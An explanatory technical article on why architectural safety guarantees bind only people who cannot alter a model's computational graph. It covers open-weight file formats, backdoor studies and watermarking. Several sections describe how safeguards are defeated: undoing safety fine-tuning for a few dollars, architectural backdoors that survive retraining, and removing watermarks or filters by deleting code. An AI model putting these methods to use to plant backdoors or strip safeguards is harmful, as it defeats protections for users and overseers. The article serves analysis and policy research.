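# Why structural guarantees bind only those who cannot alter a model's computational graph

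## Models, weight files and the code that runs them

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output, such as an answer or a label, by doing a great deal of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's weights and its computational graph. The *weights*, also called parameters, are numbers that the program multiplies and adds. Training sets their values by adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. The *computational graph*, which engineers design, is the sequence of operations the program performs and the connections between them.

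Some safety properties come from a model's weights and others from its computational graph. A chatbot refuses to help with a weapon because training gave its weights particular values. A network whose last operation squeezes every result into the range from 0 to 1 cannot output 7, whatever its weights are. This limit is firmer than a trained habit in that it holds for any weights, but it applies only to that graph, and anyone can use published weights in a different one. The limit's value therefore depends on who can change the graph, which in turn depends on how people store, share and run models.

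### One input through a small network

A programmer's guide to a model file format, mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction*, prints a complete network small enough to work through by hand. Three numbers go in and two come out. The network has 26 weights, in two tables and two short lists. The first table has three rows of four numbers and the second has four rows of two. In both, the numbers rise by 0.01 at each step, from left to right and then on to the next row:

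$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.01&\cdots&0.04\\0.05&\cdots&0.08\\0.09&\cdots&0.12\end{pmatrix},\quad b_1=(0.001,\ 0.002,\ 0.003,\ 0.004)$$

$$W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.11&0.12\\\vdots&\vdots\\0.17&0.18\end{pmatrix},\quad b_2=(0.01,\ 0.02)$$

Its graph has four operations, in this order:

$$y_1=xW_1+b_1,\qquad y_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1),\qquad z=y_2W_2+b_2,\qquad \text{out}=\sigma(z)$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last operation, the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

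For the input $x=(1,1,-1)$, the first operation takes each of the four columns of $W_1$, adds the top two entries, subtracts the bottom one and adds the matching entry of $b_1$, which gives $(-0.029,\ -0.018,\ -0.007,\ 0.004)$. ReLU turns this into $(0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.004)$. The top three rows of $W_2$ are multiplied by zero, so only its bottom row affects the third operation, which gives $(0.01068,\ 0.02072)$. The sigmoid turns that into the final output, about $(0.5027,\ 0.5052)$.

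If we keep all 26 weights but leave out the ReLU, the output becomes about $(0.5010,\ 0.5034)$. The shift is tiny because the weights are tiny, but the network now computes a different function with the same weights.

Someone could instead keep the graph and change a weight, for example by raising the first entry of $b_2$ from 0.01 to 1,000. The sigmoid's first input then rises to about 1,000, but the first output rises only to 1. Without the sigmoid, the same change would make the first output about 1,000.

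### What a developer publishes

A large language model has billions of weights and far more operations, but it divides in the same way, and the division is visible in its files. Many developers publish models on the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, and many users load models with the company's software library, Transformers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the library assembles a model. A configuration lists settings such as the number of layers. Separate modeling code, written in Python, defines the layers and the mathematical operations inside each one, and builds the network to those settings. At that stage the weights are random and the outputs are meaningless. The library then loads the trained weights into the network from a file. Hugging Face calls the skeleton an *architecture* and a set of weights for it a *checkpoint*, and warns that people use "model"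 for both.

The weight file is a collection of named arrays, which are tables of numbers with one or more dimensions. Developers split a large collection over several files and add an index. Hugging Face's example index covers six files totalling about 29 gigabytes, and the arrays have names like "model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight". Such a name is only a label that suggests where the array belongs in the graph.

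Hugging Face's *Configuration* lists the entries that all models' configuration files share: the number of layers, the number of attention heads (units that relate parts of the input to one another) and the hidden size (the width of the arrays that pass between layers). Text models add the vocabulary size. Modular, a company that makes its own software for running models, notes in its documentation that the configuration file contains neither the graph nor the weights. An engineer who moves a model to Modular's software has to write the code that builds the graph, using the configuration as a guide. The engineer will normally want the new code to reproduce the old outputs, but nothing in the weight file enforces that.

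The Transformers library includes the modeling code for the most common models, so users already have that code before they download a model. Some developers ship their own modeling code instead. Users must then turn on an option to trust it, and Hugging Face advises them to pin an exact version in case the code changes later. Either way, ordinary code running on the user's machine builds the graph. Running one set of weights in several graphs is also routine. In one example, Hugging Face loads Meta's Llama 2 7B checkpoint into three networks that predict text, classify text and answer questions, each with a different final part.

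People who write standards for open releases favour this separation. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024), from the Linux Foundation group LF AI & Data, classes the architecture as code and the parameters as data, with different licences for each. It recommends distributing the two separately so that people can study, modify and reuse either one without the other. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely cited definition of open source software, also defines an AI model as the combination of the architecture, the parameters and the code for running them.

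*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *open-weight* if anyone can download its parameters. It notes that most models described as open source are only open-weight, because their developers keep back the training data and the training pipeline. The missing data hardly matters for running or altering a model. The paper also stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

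### Files with and without the graph

Safetensors is the default format on the Hub, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). It was created because older weight files relied on pickle, Python's general-purpose method for saving objects, and opening a pickle file from a stranger could run malicious code. Safetensors removed that danger by leaving no room for code. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, and can also hold free text. The rest of the file is raw numbers. A developer could write in the header that the model should run with a final sigmoid, but the note would not affect the computation.

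PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has a similar structure called the *state dictionary*, which matches each layer to its arrays. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018) prints one for a small image classifier. It holds ten arrays for five layers, with 62,006 numbers in all. The classifier's code also applies ReLU four times and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch of its input, twice. The state dictionary doesn't include these six steps because they have no learned numbers to save. Someone who had only the file would need another source to know that the model uses them.

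The sigmoid in the small network above has no learned numbers either, so a state dictionary would list the same four arrays with or without it. However, PyTorch also saves *buffers*, numbers that a layer keeps without learning them in the usual way, such as running averages. An engineer could store the limits of a permitted range as a buffer. The file would then contain the limits but not the operation that applies them.

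ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving models between software, does store the graph. In the ONNX specification, a saved graph consists of descriptive metadata, a list of parameters and a list of nodes, where each node names an operation, its inputs and its outputs. The small network above is an ONNX model, and its sigmoid is one line in the same file as the weights. The encoding that ONNX uses caps a file at two gigabytes, but a model like Llama 3.1 8B needs at least sixteen for its weights. The weight arrays of such large models therefore go into separate files, and the graph refers to them.

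A stored graph records the intended computation but can still be edited. The official ONNX introduction mentions a script that converts a stored graph into a Python program, which a user may edit to change the graph. ONNX's *Introduction to the IR* documents a toolkit with functions to append, insert, remove and reorder nodes and then save the result. The chip maker NVIDIA offers another, described in its *ONNX GraphSurgeon API*. Engineers have ordinary reasons for such edits. One example in ONNX's *Graph transformation patterns* replaces dropout, an operation that randomly zeroes values during training, with a node that passes its input through unchanged. Another replaces a ReLU in the same way.

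The holder also chooses the software that executes the graph. The specification does not prescribe how to execute it, and allows the software to replace the file's implementation of some operations with its own.

### Structural guarantees and learned properties

A *structural guarantee* is a property that a given graph has for every possible setting of its weights to ordinary numbers. For example, no choice of the small network's 26 numbers can push an output below 0 or above 1. The sigmoid that enforces this limit is a *constraint layer*, an operation placed in the graph to enforce a structural guarantee. The definition specifies ordinary numbers because computers also have a special value for "not a number". Safetensors does not screen out this value, and a sigmoid that receives it returns it.

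A *learned property* is a property a model has only because training gave its weights particular values. A chatbot's habit of refusing some requests is the standard example. Nothing in the graph of a typical language model distinguishes a refusal from any other text, and a model with the same graph but different weights could comply with those requests.

Developers instil much of this behaviour through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. Fine-tuning can also undo it. An *adapter* makes fine-tuning cheaper by adding a small set of new weights to the model, along with the few operations needed to use them. Training then adjusts only the new weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys experiments on removing safety training and concludes that safety behaviour from fine-tuning is shallow and cheap to reverse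 for anyone with the weights. In one of these experiments, Lermen and colleagues used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's chatbot Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals by accident.

*Distillation* trains a new model to reproduce an existing model's outputs. The person doing it needs those outputs but not the existing model's weights, and can give the new model any computational graph.

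### Four kinds of access

How far someone can alter a model's behaviour depends on what they can reach. Four kinds of access matter for structural guarantees:

1. *Sending queries.* The person submits inputs and sees outputs, as the customers of a chatbot do. Programs can do the same through an API, an interface that passes requests to the provider's computers.
2. *Supplying training data.* The provider fine-tunes the model on examples that the customer sends in, then runs the result on the provider's own machines. The customer influences the weights without ever seeing them.
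3. *Editing weights.* The person can set the numbers directly, to any values.
4. *Editing the graph.* The person can add, remove or replace operations, or run the weights in an entirely different network.

People can undo a model's safety training by supplying data, even without access to the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, using only the company's fine-tuning service, with as few as ten examples and less than $0.20 in fees. The experiment compromised a learned property. Customers of such a service cannot choose which operations the provider's computers carry out, so they could not have removed a sigmoid at the end of the graph.

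Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has all four kinds of access, because the weights and the code that builds the graph are both on a disk they control. Letting a person edit the weights but not the graph takes some engineering, because the machine has to accept whatever numbers that person supplies and still run them through one fixed set of operations.

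## Why a structural guarantee covers every weight setting but only one graph

Write $f(A,w)$ for the function a model computes when computational graph $A$ runs with weights $w$. Let $P$ be a property that a function can have, such as "for every input, each output lies between 0 and 1". A structural guarantee and a learned property then differ in how many weight settings they cover:

$$\text{structural guarantee:}\quad f(A,w)\ \text{has}\ P\ \text{for every}\ w$$

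$$\text{learned property:}\quad f(A,w^*)\ \text{has}\ P\ \text{for the trained weights}\ w^*$$

As before, "every $w$" covers ordinary numbers only.

Both claims are about $A$ and imply nothing about $f(B,w)$ for a different graph $B$, even when $w$ is the same. No proof could extend either claim to all graphs, because if $P$ is worth guaranteeing, some function lacks it, and an engineer can write a graph that computes that function.

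An arbitrary new graph would often destroy whatever made the weights valuable, but a developer who relies on this must show that $P$ holds in every graph where the weights are still useful. A proof about $A$ does not show this, and for simple constraint layers it is false. For example, removing the final sigmoid from the 26-weight network described earlier removes the limit on its outputs. Because a sigmoid never changes the order of two numbers, the weights remain just as useful to someone who only wants to know which output is larger.

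As long as the graph stays the same, however, a structural guarantee covers all training in advance. Fine-tuning moves a model through a series of weight settings, and the guarantee already holds at each of them. The developer does not need to know what data someone will use, how long they will train or whether they mean harm. A learned property holds at $w^*$ and usually at many settings nearby, but training can lead out of that region. Developers can try to widen the region or make leaving it take more training. This makes the property harder to remove, but does not make it hold at every setting.

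The table applies these definitions to the four kinds of access. The symbol $w'$ stands for new weights.

| What the person can do | Function that results | Learned property | Structural guarantee of $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send queries | $f(A,w^*)$ | Unchanged, gaps included | Holds |
| Supply training data | $f(A,w')$, with $w'$ from the provider's training | Can fail | Holds |
| Edit weights | $f(A,w')$, with any $w'$ | Can fail | Holds |
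| Edit the graph | $f(B,w')$ | Can fail | Can fail |

Queries don't change the function, but a chatbot's refusals never covered every input, so users can find phrasings that get past them, known as jailbreaks. The entry for training data assumes that the provider trains and runs $A$ itself. A service that attaches an adapter runs a slightly larger graph, so the provider has to check that the guarantee covers the additions. The table also leaves out distillation, which produces a new model that $A$'s guarantee does not cover.

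### A score that can never fall

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on two inputs, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for savings. The lender wants to be sure that more income or more savings never lowers anyone's score. The score is a weighted sum:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

This has the desired property exactly when neither weight is negative. The lender's engineers could train the weights and hope that they stay positive. Instead they let training adjust two other numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and have the graph compute the weights from them:

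$$w_1=e^{v_1},\qquad w_2=e^{v_2}$$

The exponential $e^v$ is positive for every number $v$, so no values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ can make the score fall as an input rises.

With $v=(0.7,\,-0.7)$ the weights are about $(2.01,\ 0.50)$. An applicant with $x=(1,1)$ scores 2.51, and one more unit of savings raises that to 3.01. Now suppose new training data favour applicants with low savings, and training moves $v_2$ by $-0.8$, to $-1.5$. The second weight drops to 0.22, so another unit of savings still raises the score, but only by 0.22. Ten further steps of the same size would take $v_2$ to $-9.5$ and the weight to about 0.00007, which is still positive. In 32-bit arithmetic, a $v_2$ of $-200$ gives a weight that rounds to exactly zero. The score then no longer depends on savings, but it does not fall as they rise.

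Someone who holds the model can compute the two weights once, save them as plain numbers and train those directly. The new graph, $B$, has no exponential, so a step of $-0.8$ takes the second weight from 0.50 to $-0.30$. The applicant with $x=(1,1)$ then scores 1.71, and the one with an extra unit of savings scores 1.41.

Before that step, $B$ gave exactly the same scores as $A$, so it also had the property, but only because of the particular weights it started with. Saving the weights as plain numbers had turned a structural guarantee of $A$ into a learned property of $B$.

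Comparing steps of equal size understates the difference. In gradient descent, the basic method of training, the size of a step depends on how strongly the score responds to the number being adjusted. In $A$, the score's response to $v_2$ is $w_2x_2$, which shrinks as the weight approaches zero, so training slows down. In $B$, the response to $w_2$ is $x_2$. With $x_2=1$, data that move $v_2$ by $-0.8$ in $A$ would move $w_2$ by about $-1.61$ in $B$, to $-1.11$.

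### Evidence from backdoors

Experiments on *backdoors* give evidence that fixed structure outlasts retraining. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a secret trigger in the input. Most backdoors are in the weights, so a user can try to remove them by retraining. Some researchers have put backdoors in the graph instead, which allows a direct comparison between a learned property and a structural one.

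*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared a structural backdoor with two weight-based ones. In BadNets, the attacker adds doctored images to the training data, and in Handcrafted, the attacker edits a trained network's weights by hand. The trigger in each case was a small checkerboard in the corner of an image.

All three backdoors worked when the user ran the model as supplied. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the trigger cut accuracy from about 80% to 10%, the same as random guessing, for both BadNets and the structural backdoor, and from 77% to about 20% for Handcrafted.

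The differences appeared with further training. In one experiment, the attacker supplied a model that classified German traffic signs, and the user fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after a single pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the structural backdoor kept working.

In a harsher test, Bober-Irizar and colleagues discarded the attacker's weights altogether. They took VGG-11 networks, a common design for classifying images, that had learned CIFAR-10 with one of the three backdoors. They reset all the weights to random values and trained the networks to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities, repeating the training 50 times for each kind of backdoor. Afterwards, the trigger affected the networks with weight-based backdoors no more than a network that had never had one. In networks with the structural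 backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In the examples they printed, these networks labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith. The structural backdoor also made the networks modestly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

The version that Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) presented at a computer vision conference adds an experiment in which the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give. After the model was retrained from scratch, the trigger produced the chosen label every time, whichever label it was.

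Some architectural effects are less durable. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also used a program to search for architectures that would respond to a trigger. It found some that responded weakly, but fine-tuning removed the response within a few passes through the data. They explain that if a backdoor sometimes activates during training, training can adjust other weights to cancel it. Those architectures made a behaviour likely but did not guarantee it for every $w$.

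Even the backdoor that survived the celebrity test came without a proof, and Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* that training might have disabled it. They designed backdoors whose effect provably holds for all weights. In their worked example, the network outputs only zeros whenever the trigger is present. They sorted these designs into twelve types and trained one of each on CIFAR-10. All twelve had a 100% success rate and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

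To check that the backdoors did not disturb training, Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without them from the same random starting point. The final weights were bit-for-bit identical. They also trained a ResNet18 network in its ordinary graph, where it reached 92.96% accuracy, and then loaded its weights into graphs with backdoors. With the most precise triggers, accuracy stayed within 0.01 percentage points of that figure. Someone given one of these weight files could not tell from the weights whether the original graph had a backdoor, and the model they ran would have one only if the graph they loaded the weights into did.

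The same researchers then tried changing the graph as a defence. They placed one small trainable layer in front of the network and another behind it. This disrupted the backdoors, which retraining every weight could not do, with little loss of accuracy. They describe the backdoors as partially disabled, because the original graph is still there inside the larger one and would still respond to its trigger. But the new front layer transforms each image first, so the attacker's pattern no longer reaches the original graph in the form that triggers the backdoor.

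Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, attribute a more striking result to Langford and colleagues. The survey reports that on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the structural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time after a full reset and clean retraining, against under 2% for a BadNets backdoor. The 2024 paper contains neither that figure nor an ImageNet retraining test, but the number may come from a later version that Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) published under the same title at a security conference. Even without that number, the celebrity experiment and the proof for all weights support the case for persistence.

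### What a fixed operation can recognise

The backdoor experiments show that behaviour built into a graph can persist through any amount of training if the graph stays fixed. They do not show that developers could build in useful safety properties the same way, because a backdoor is unusually easy to build into a graph. Its trigger is an exact pattern that the attacker picks in advance, so a fixed formula can test for it. Its effect can be crude, such as a wrong label or a row of zeros.

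The fixed part of a graph is also limited in what data it can use. Bober-Irizar and colleagues had to look for the trigger in the original image, because once an image has passed through several layers with unknown weights, nobody can say in advance what the resulting numbers represent. Langford and colleagues state more generally that a structural backdoor has to work from data whose meaning is clear without knowing the trained weights. In a typical network, that leaves the raw input, the final output and perhaps the output of a component whose weights never change.

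A structural safeguard has the same limit, because it also has to work for every $w$. It can still guarantee some useful properties. If a network outputs a motor's speed, a fixed operation can cap that speed. If no path in the graph connects an applicant's postcode to a credit score, the score cannot depend on the postcode entry, although it may still depend on other inputs that correlate with the postcode.

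"Refuse harmful requests" does not fit a structural guarantee, because no known formula over the raw text can recognise every harmful request. People can ask for help with a weapon in any language, as a chemistry exercise or as a scene in a novel. Recognising all of these takes a broad understanding of language and the world, which a language model has only because of its weights.

Many proposed structural guarantees can be ruled out by giving the graph random weights, as the Transformers library does before it loads a checkpoint, and checking whether the property still holds. A network that ends in a sigmoid still keeps its outputs between 0 and 1. A language model with random weights answers a harmful request with gibberish instead of refusing, so the graph doesn't guarantee refusal. A property can pass this test and still not be guaranteed, because a structural guarantee has to hold for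 every weight setting. For example, a model that produces gibberish gives no harmful help, but the same graph can also take weights that someone has trained to comply with harmful requests.

A developer could get closer by freezing a trained classifier inside the graph. The classifier would check each request, and a fixed operation would replace the model's answer with a refusal whenever the classifier flagged the request. The model would still refuse every flagged request however anyone fine-tuned the rest of it. This would be a structural guarantee, but only that the model refuses what the classifier flags. The classifier's ability to recognise harm is still learned, and a disguised request that it misses goes through. The guarantee also depends on treating the classifier's weights as part of the graph, because anyone who can change them can make it flag nothing.

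Few of the properties people want from a general-purpose chatbot pass these tests. Honesty and refusing to help with cyberattacks, for example, depend on what a text means and the situation in which someone uses it. Those that do pass mostly concern the form of an output or which inputs can affect it.

### The proposal to embed safeguards in the architecture

Some policy researchers nevertheless look to architecture to make open releases safer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should release models openly only to the extent that they can demonstrate safety. They want investment in safeguards that would let more capable models qualify, and they call "embedding safeguards directly into model architecture" essential to reducing malicious reuse of open-weight models.

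They name three promising techniques, and none of them clearly provides a structural guarantee that would bind someone who holds the weights:

- *Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR)*, in their description, adds defensive layers that resist removal. If these are separate operations in the graph, a holder can run the weights in a graph without them. If the resistance comes from the values of the weights, it is a learned property that is harder than usual to train away.
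- *Deep-Lock* would encrypt the parameters so that only users with a key could modify the model. This is a way of controlling access, and it says nothing about what an authorised user could do with the decrypted weights.
- *Machine unlearning* tries to erase dangerous knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. If it succeeds, the dangerous ability is missing from the weights, which is useful in any graph. But the result is again a fact about one setting of the weights, and further training could restore what the developer removed.

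Özcan and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They call the techniques early-stage and technically demanding, and say it is unclear whether unlearning can withstand deliberate retraining. Elsewhere in the paper, they write about building safety into the weights and the means of distribution. The difference in wording matters because a safeguard in the weights has to survive training, while one in the graph has to survive edits to the graph, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

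The proposal is stronger as a protection against accidents. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as noted earlier, and Özcan and colleagues add that standard evaluations often miss the damage. Such fine-tuning cannot weaken a structural guarantee. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to recommend doses could rely on a built-in maximum dose without retesting it after every update, as long as the software still runs the same graph.

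Langford and colleagues observe that people rarely edit an architecture they have downloaded, partly because small changes can noticeably affect performance. But other software can change the graph without the user's knowledge. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which a compromised export tool or compiler (a program that converts a model into a form suited to particular hardware) inserts extra operations after training. They recommend keeping a reference copy of the intended architecture and comparing the exported model with it. An honest user could use the same check to confirm that a safeguard was still in place, but a user who wanted to remove the safeguard would have no reason to run it.

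For this reason, the durability of structural backdoors is a poor guide to that of structural safeguards. Backdoors persist partly because their victims do not know about them. In a small study by Langford and colleagues, eleven people from a university computer science department examined network code for two minutes at a time. They found only about 37% of the backdoors present, even though they knew the code might contain one. The researchers treat this result as anecdotal because the sample was small. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard from an open-weight model has a much easier search. The developer has probably announced the safeguard, the code that builds the graph is available, and there is no time limit.

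Licence terms could forbid changes to the graph, but they would be difficult to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Their proposals to restrict access fit the problem better. Developers of high-risk models could limit downloads to vetted researchers, or let people work with a model in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that does not give them the raw weights. Vetting reduces the number of people who could run the weights in another graph. A sandbox can prevent its users from doing so if its operator fixes the graph and keeps the weights from leaking.

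## Deleting a safeguard from the code, and moving it into the weights

The easiest edit to a computational graph is to leave out an operation that the rest of the model does not depend on, but few operations qualify. If someone deleted the ReLUs from a trained language model, every later layer would receive numbers unlike any that occurred in training, and the output would probably be nonsense. But when a developer adds an operation at the very end, after training, no other operation uses its result, and the weights were learned without it. A user who leaves it out gets the output that the model had already computed.

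Watermarking is a good example because developers have tried it in both the code and the weights. A *watermark* is a signal in an image or a text that people do not notice but a detector can find. A website can use one to recognise AI-generated pictures, for example.

### One line of code

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, came with code that added a watermark to every finished picture. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *The Stable Signature* that users could remove the watermarking by marking a single line of code so that the computer skips it ("commenting out" the line).

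While that line was in place, the watermarking step was structural. It changed each picture by a fixed formula, so it would also have processed the static that a generator with random weights produces. But users lost nothing by leaving it out, because a picture looks the same with or without an invisible mark. Removing the final sigmoid from a classifier, by contrast, at least changes the numbers the user gets.

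Many text watermarks have the same weakness. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score $v_i$, turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{v_i}$, and then the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In a well-known scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key and the preceding tokens select part of the vocabulary as a "green list", which changes at each step. The software adds a bonus $\delta$ to the green tokens' scores before it picks:

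$$\hat v_i = v_i+\delta \ \text{ if token } i \text{ is green},\qquad \hat v_i = v_i \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With $\delta=2.3$, the bonus multiplies a green token's odds by about 10. If two tokens each had a 50% chance and only one is green, the green one's chance rises to 91%. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text. If each green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones, give or take 6, so a text with 100 is almost certainly watermarked.

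The software applies this bonus at every step, whatever the model's weights are. This does not guarantee detection, because the bonus has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. The weight file contains no part of the scheme. The model outputs unmarked scores, and the code that picks the tokens runs on the user's machine. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) therefore consider such schemes unsuitable for open-weight models.

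Other safeguards that are separate from the model can also be removed. Developers often surround a chatbot with filters that screen requests and answers, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes these as trivial to disable on open models. Tse and colleagues conclude the same about guard models, which are separate models that do the screening. A check that the user has permission to run the model is just as easy to disable if it is an ordinary step in the program.

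The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by over 100 experts, lists three ways malicious actors can get around an open-weight model's safeguards: fine-tuning it for harmful uses, undoing its safety training, and removing "parts of the code designed to prevent harmful uses". It adds that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this. But when the change is a single line, lack of skill is weak protection, because one person can make the change and publish the edited program for everyone else.

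### Training the mark into an image decoder

Fernandez and colleagues looked for a mark that would survive edits to the code. Stable Diffusion and similar generators first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a network called the *decoder* turns into pixels. A user can skip a separate watermarking step but still needs a decoder to see the picture. Their method, Stable Signature, changes the decoder so that every picture it produces contains the mark.

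They start by training two other networks together. One hides a 48-bit message in a picture, and the other, the *extractor*, reads it back. Between the two, the training program crops or compresses the picture, so the extractor learns to read damaged copies. The researchers then discard the first network. They choose one 48-bit signature and fine-tune the decoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_m+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

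$\mathcal{L}_m$ measures how far the extractor's reading is from the signature, $\mathcal{L}_i$ measures how visibly the picture differs from the original decoder's version, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training takes about a minute on one graphics processor and uses fewer than 500 images. It changes the decoder's weights but not its graph.

To test a picture, the developer counts how many of the 48 bits match the signature. In an unmarked picture each bit is effectively a coin flip, so the chance that at least 44 match is

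$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=44}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\approx 7.6\times10^{-10}$$

At a false-alarm rate of one in a billion, Stable Signature detected 99% of unedited pictures. It detected 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

Moving the watermark into the weights reduced accuracy only slightly. Fernandez and colleagues' extractor read 99% of the bits correctly in unedited pictures, compared with about 100% for the best separate watermark they tried and 86% for the method that Stable Diffusion had used. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) reports a similar result for two newer kinds of generator. With the mark trained into them, average accuracy was 94.8% and 89.1%, compared with 95.2% and 90.6% for the separate watermarkers they learned from.

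However, the mark had become a learned property. With random weights, the same decoder would produce static, and the extractor would find no signature in it. The mark also depends on keeping the original decoder secret, because anyone who has it can use it instead.

Fernandez and colleagues tried to remove their Stable Signature watermark by fine-tuning, but the pictures visibly deteriorated before the watermark had faded much. Other researchers have since removed it this way. Fernandez and colleagues also averaged the weights of two decoders with different signatures. The bits that the two signatures shared survived, and the rest became random.

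### A mark in a language model's last layer

The last layer of a language model is a large table of weights, $U$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Earlier layers summarise the text so far as a list of numbers, $h$, and multiplying the two gives the scores, $v=Uh$. OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues, adds an offset $\Delta W$ to this table before release:

$$(U+\Delta W)\,h = Uh+\Delta W h$$

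The term $\Delta W h$ acts as the green-list bonus. Since $h$ depends on the preceding text, so does the bonus. Bakshi and colleagues build the offset as a product of three tables, $\Delta W=GSP$. $P$ converts $h$ into numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings, $S$ uses those numbers to choose from a fixed set of green lists, and $G$ holds the bonuses for each list. Choosing lists by meaning helps the mark survive rewording. When another language model paraphrased the marked text, the detector still caught 91% of it for Llama 2 7B and 79% for Mistral 7B.

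The developer publishes only the sum $U+\Delta W$, so the code has no separate operation to leave out. Deleting the whole layer would destroy the model's ability to write. Bakshi and colleagues reset the layer to random values and retrained it on 800 million tokens, but the model's text still had a *perplexity* (a measure of how unlikely a text is according to another language model) of 352, compared with 15 for the watermarked model.

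The detector compares how probable a text is under the marked model and under the original, and averages the difference over its tokens:

$$\text{score}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

The developer must therefore keep the original table private, and cannot use the method on a model whose original weights are already public. The score also has no known chance level, because the typical OpenStamp score of an unmarked text depends on who or what wrote it. Bakshi and colleagues have to set their threshold from samples, whereas Kirchenbauer's scheme allows an exact calculation of how many green tokens an unmarked text should contain.

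OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of the texts generated by a watermarked Llama 2 7B, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. At similar text quality, one rival method for open-weight models detected about 87% and two others detected 45–55%. Watermarking hardly changed the model's scores on three standard tests of reasoning and comprehension.

### What happens when users change the weights

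Users change the weights of open models all the time, usually without thinking about watermarks. They *quantize* models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. They fine-tune models for particular jobs. They also *merge* models that share a graph, typically by averaging their weights, to combine what each does well.

The table gives detection rates after such changes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Besides OpenStamp, it covers GaussMark, which adds random noise to some of a model's weights, and *MarkTune* (2025), which fine-tunes a mark into the model. The figures for merging GaussMark come from *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026). The rows use different models and texts, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

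| Watermark | Before | 8-bit quantization | Instruction fine-tuning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp (Bakshi and colleagues) | 99.8% | 100% | 69.9% | – |
| GaussMark (Bakshi and colleagues) | 84.6% | 84.2% | 30.1% | – |
| GaussMark (Scharff and colleagues) | about 89% | – | – | about 34% |
| MarkTune (*MarkTune*) | 96.4% | 75.4% | – | 58.4% |

Quantization often leaves a watermark intact. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) explains that engineers design quantization to change a model's behaviour as little as possible, and the watermark is part of that behaviour. Quantization can still weaken the watermark, as MarkTune's fall from 96% to 75% shows.

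The fine-tuning column shows detection in answers to instructions, the kind of text that the fine-tuning taught the models to write. On news text, detection was still 100% for the same fine-tuned OpenStamp model. Bakshi and colleagues also simulated an attempt to remove the marks by fine-tuning on about 60 million tokens of web text. This weakened all the marks, but OpenStamp's weakened the least.

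Merging a marked model with an unmarked one weakens the mark by averaging their weights. If one model carries an OpenStamp-style offset and the other is otherwise identical, the new table is $U+\tfrac12\Delta W$ and the bonus halves. With a bonus of 1.15 instead of 2.3, the green token's chance in the earlier example rises from 50% to only 76%. Merging weakens the mark even if nobody intends it to. Scharff and colleagues count over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face.

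Their remedy is to simulate merging during training. At every step, the training program temporarily averages the model with its unmarked original, in random proportions, and adjusts the weights so that the average also carries the mark. For one common merging method, this raised detection after merging by an average of 25 percentage points, and by up to 51, compared with ordinary training of the same mark. Detection before merging was almost unchanged, at 98.0% for English text compared with 98.7% under ordinary training.

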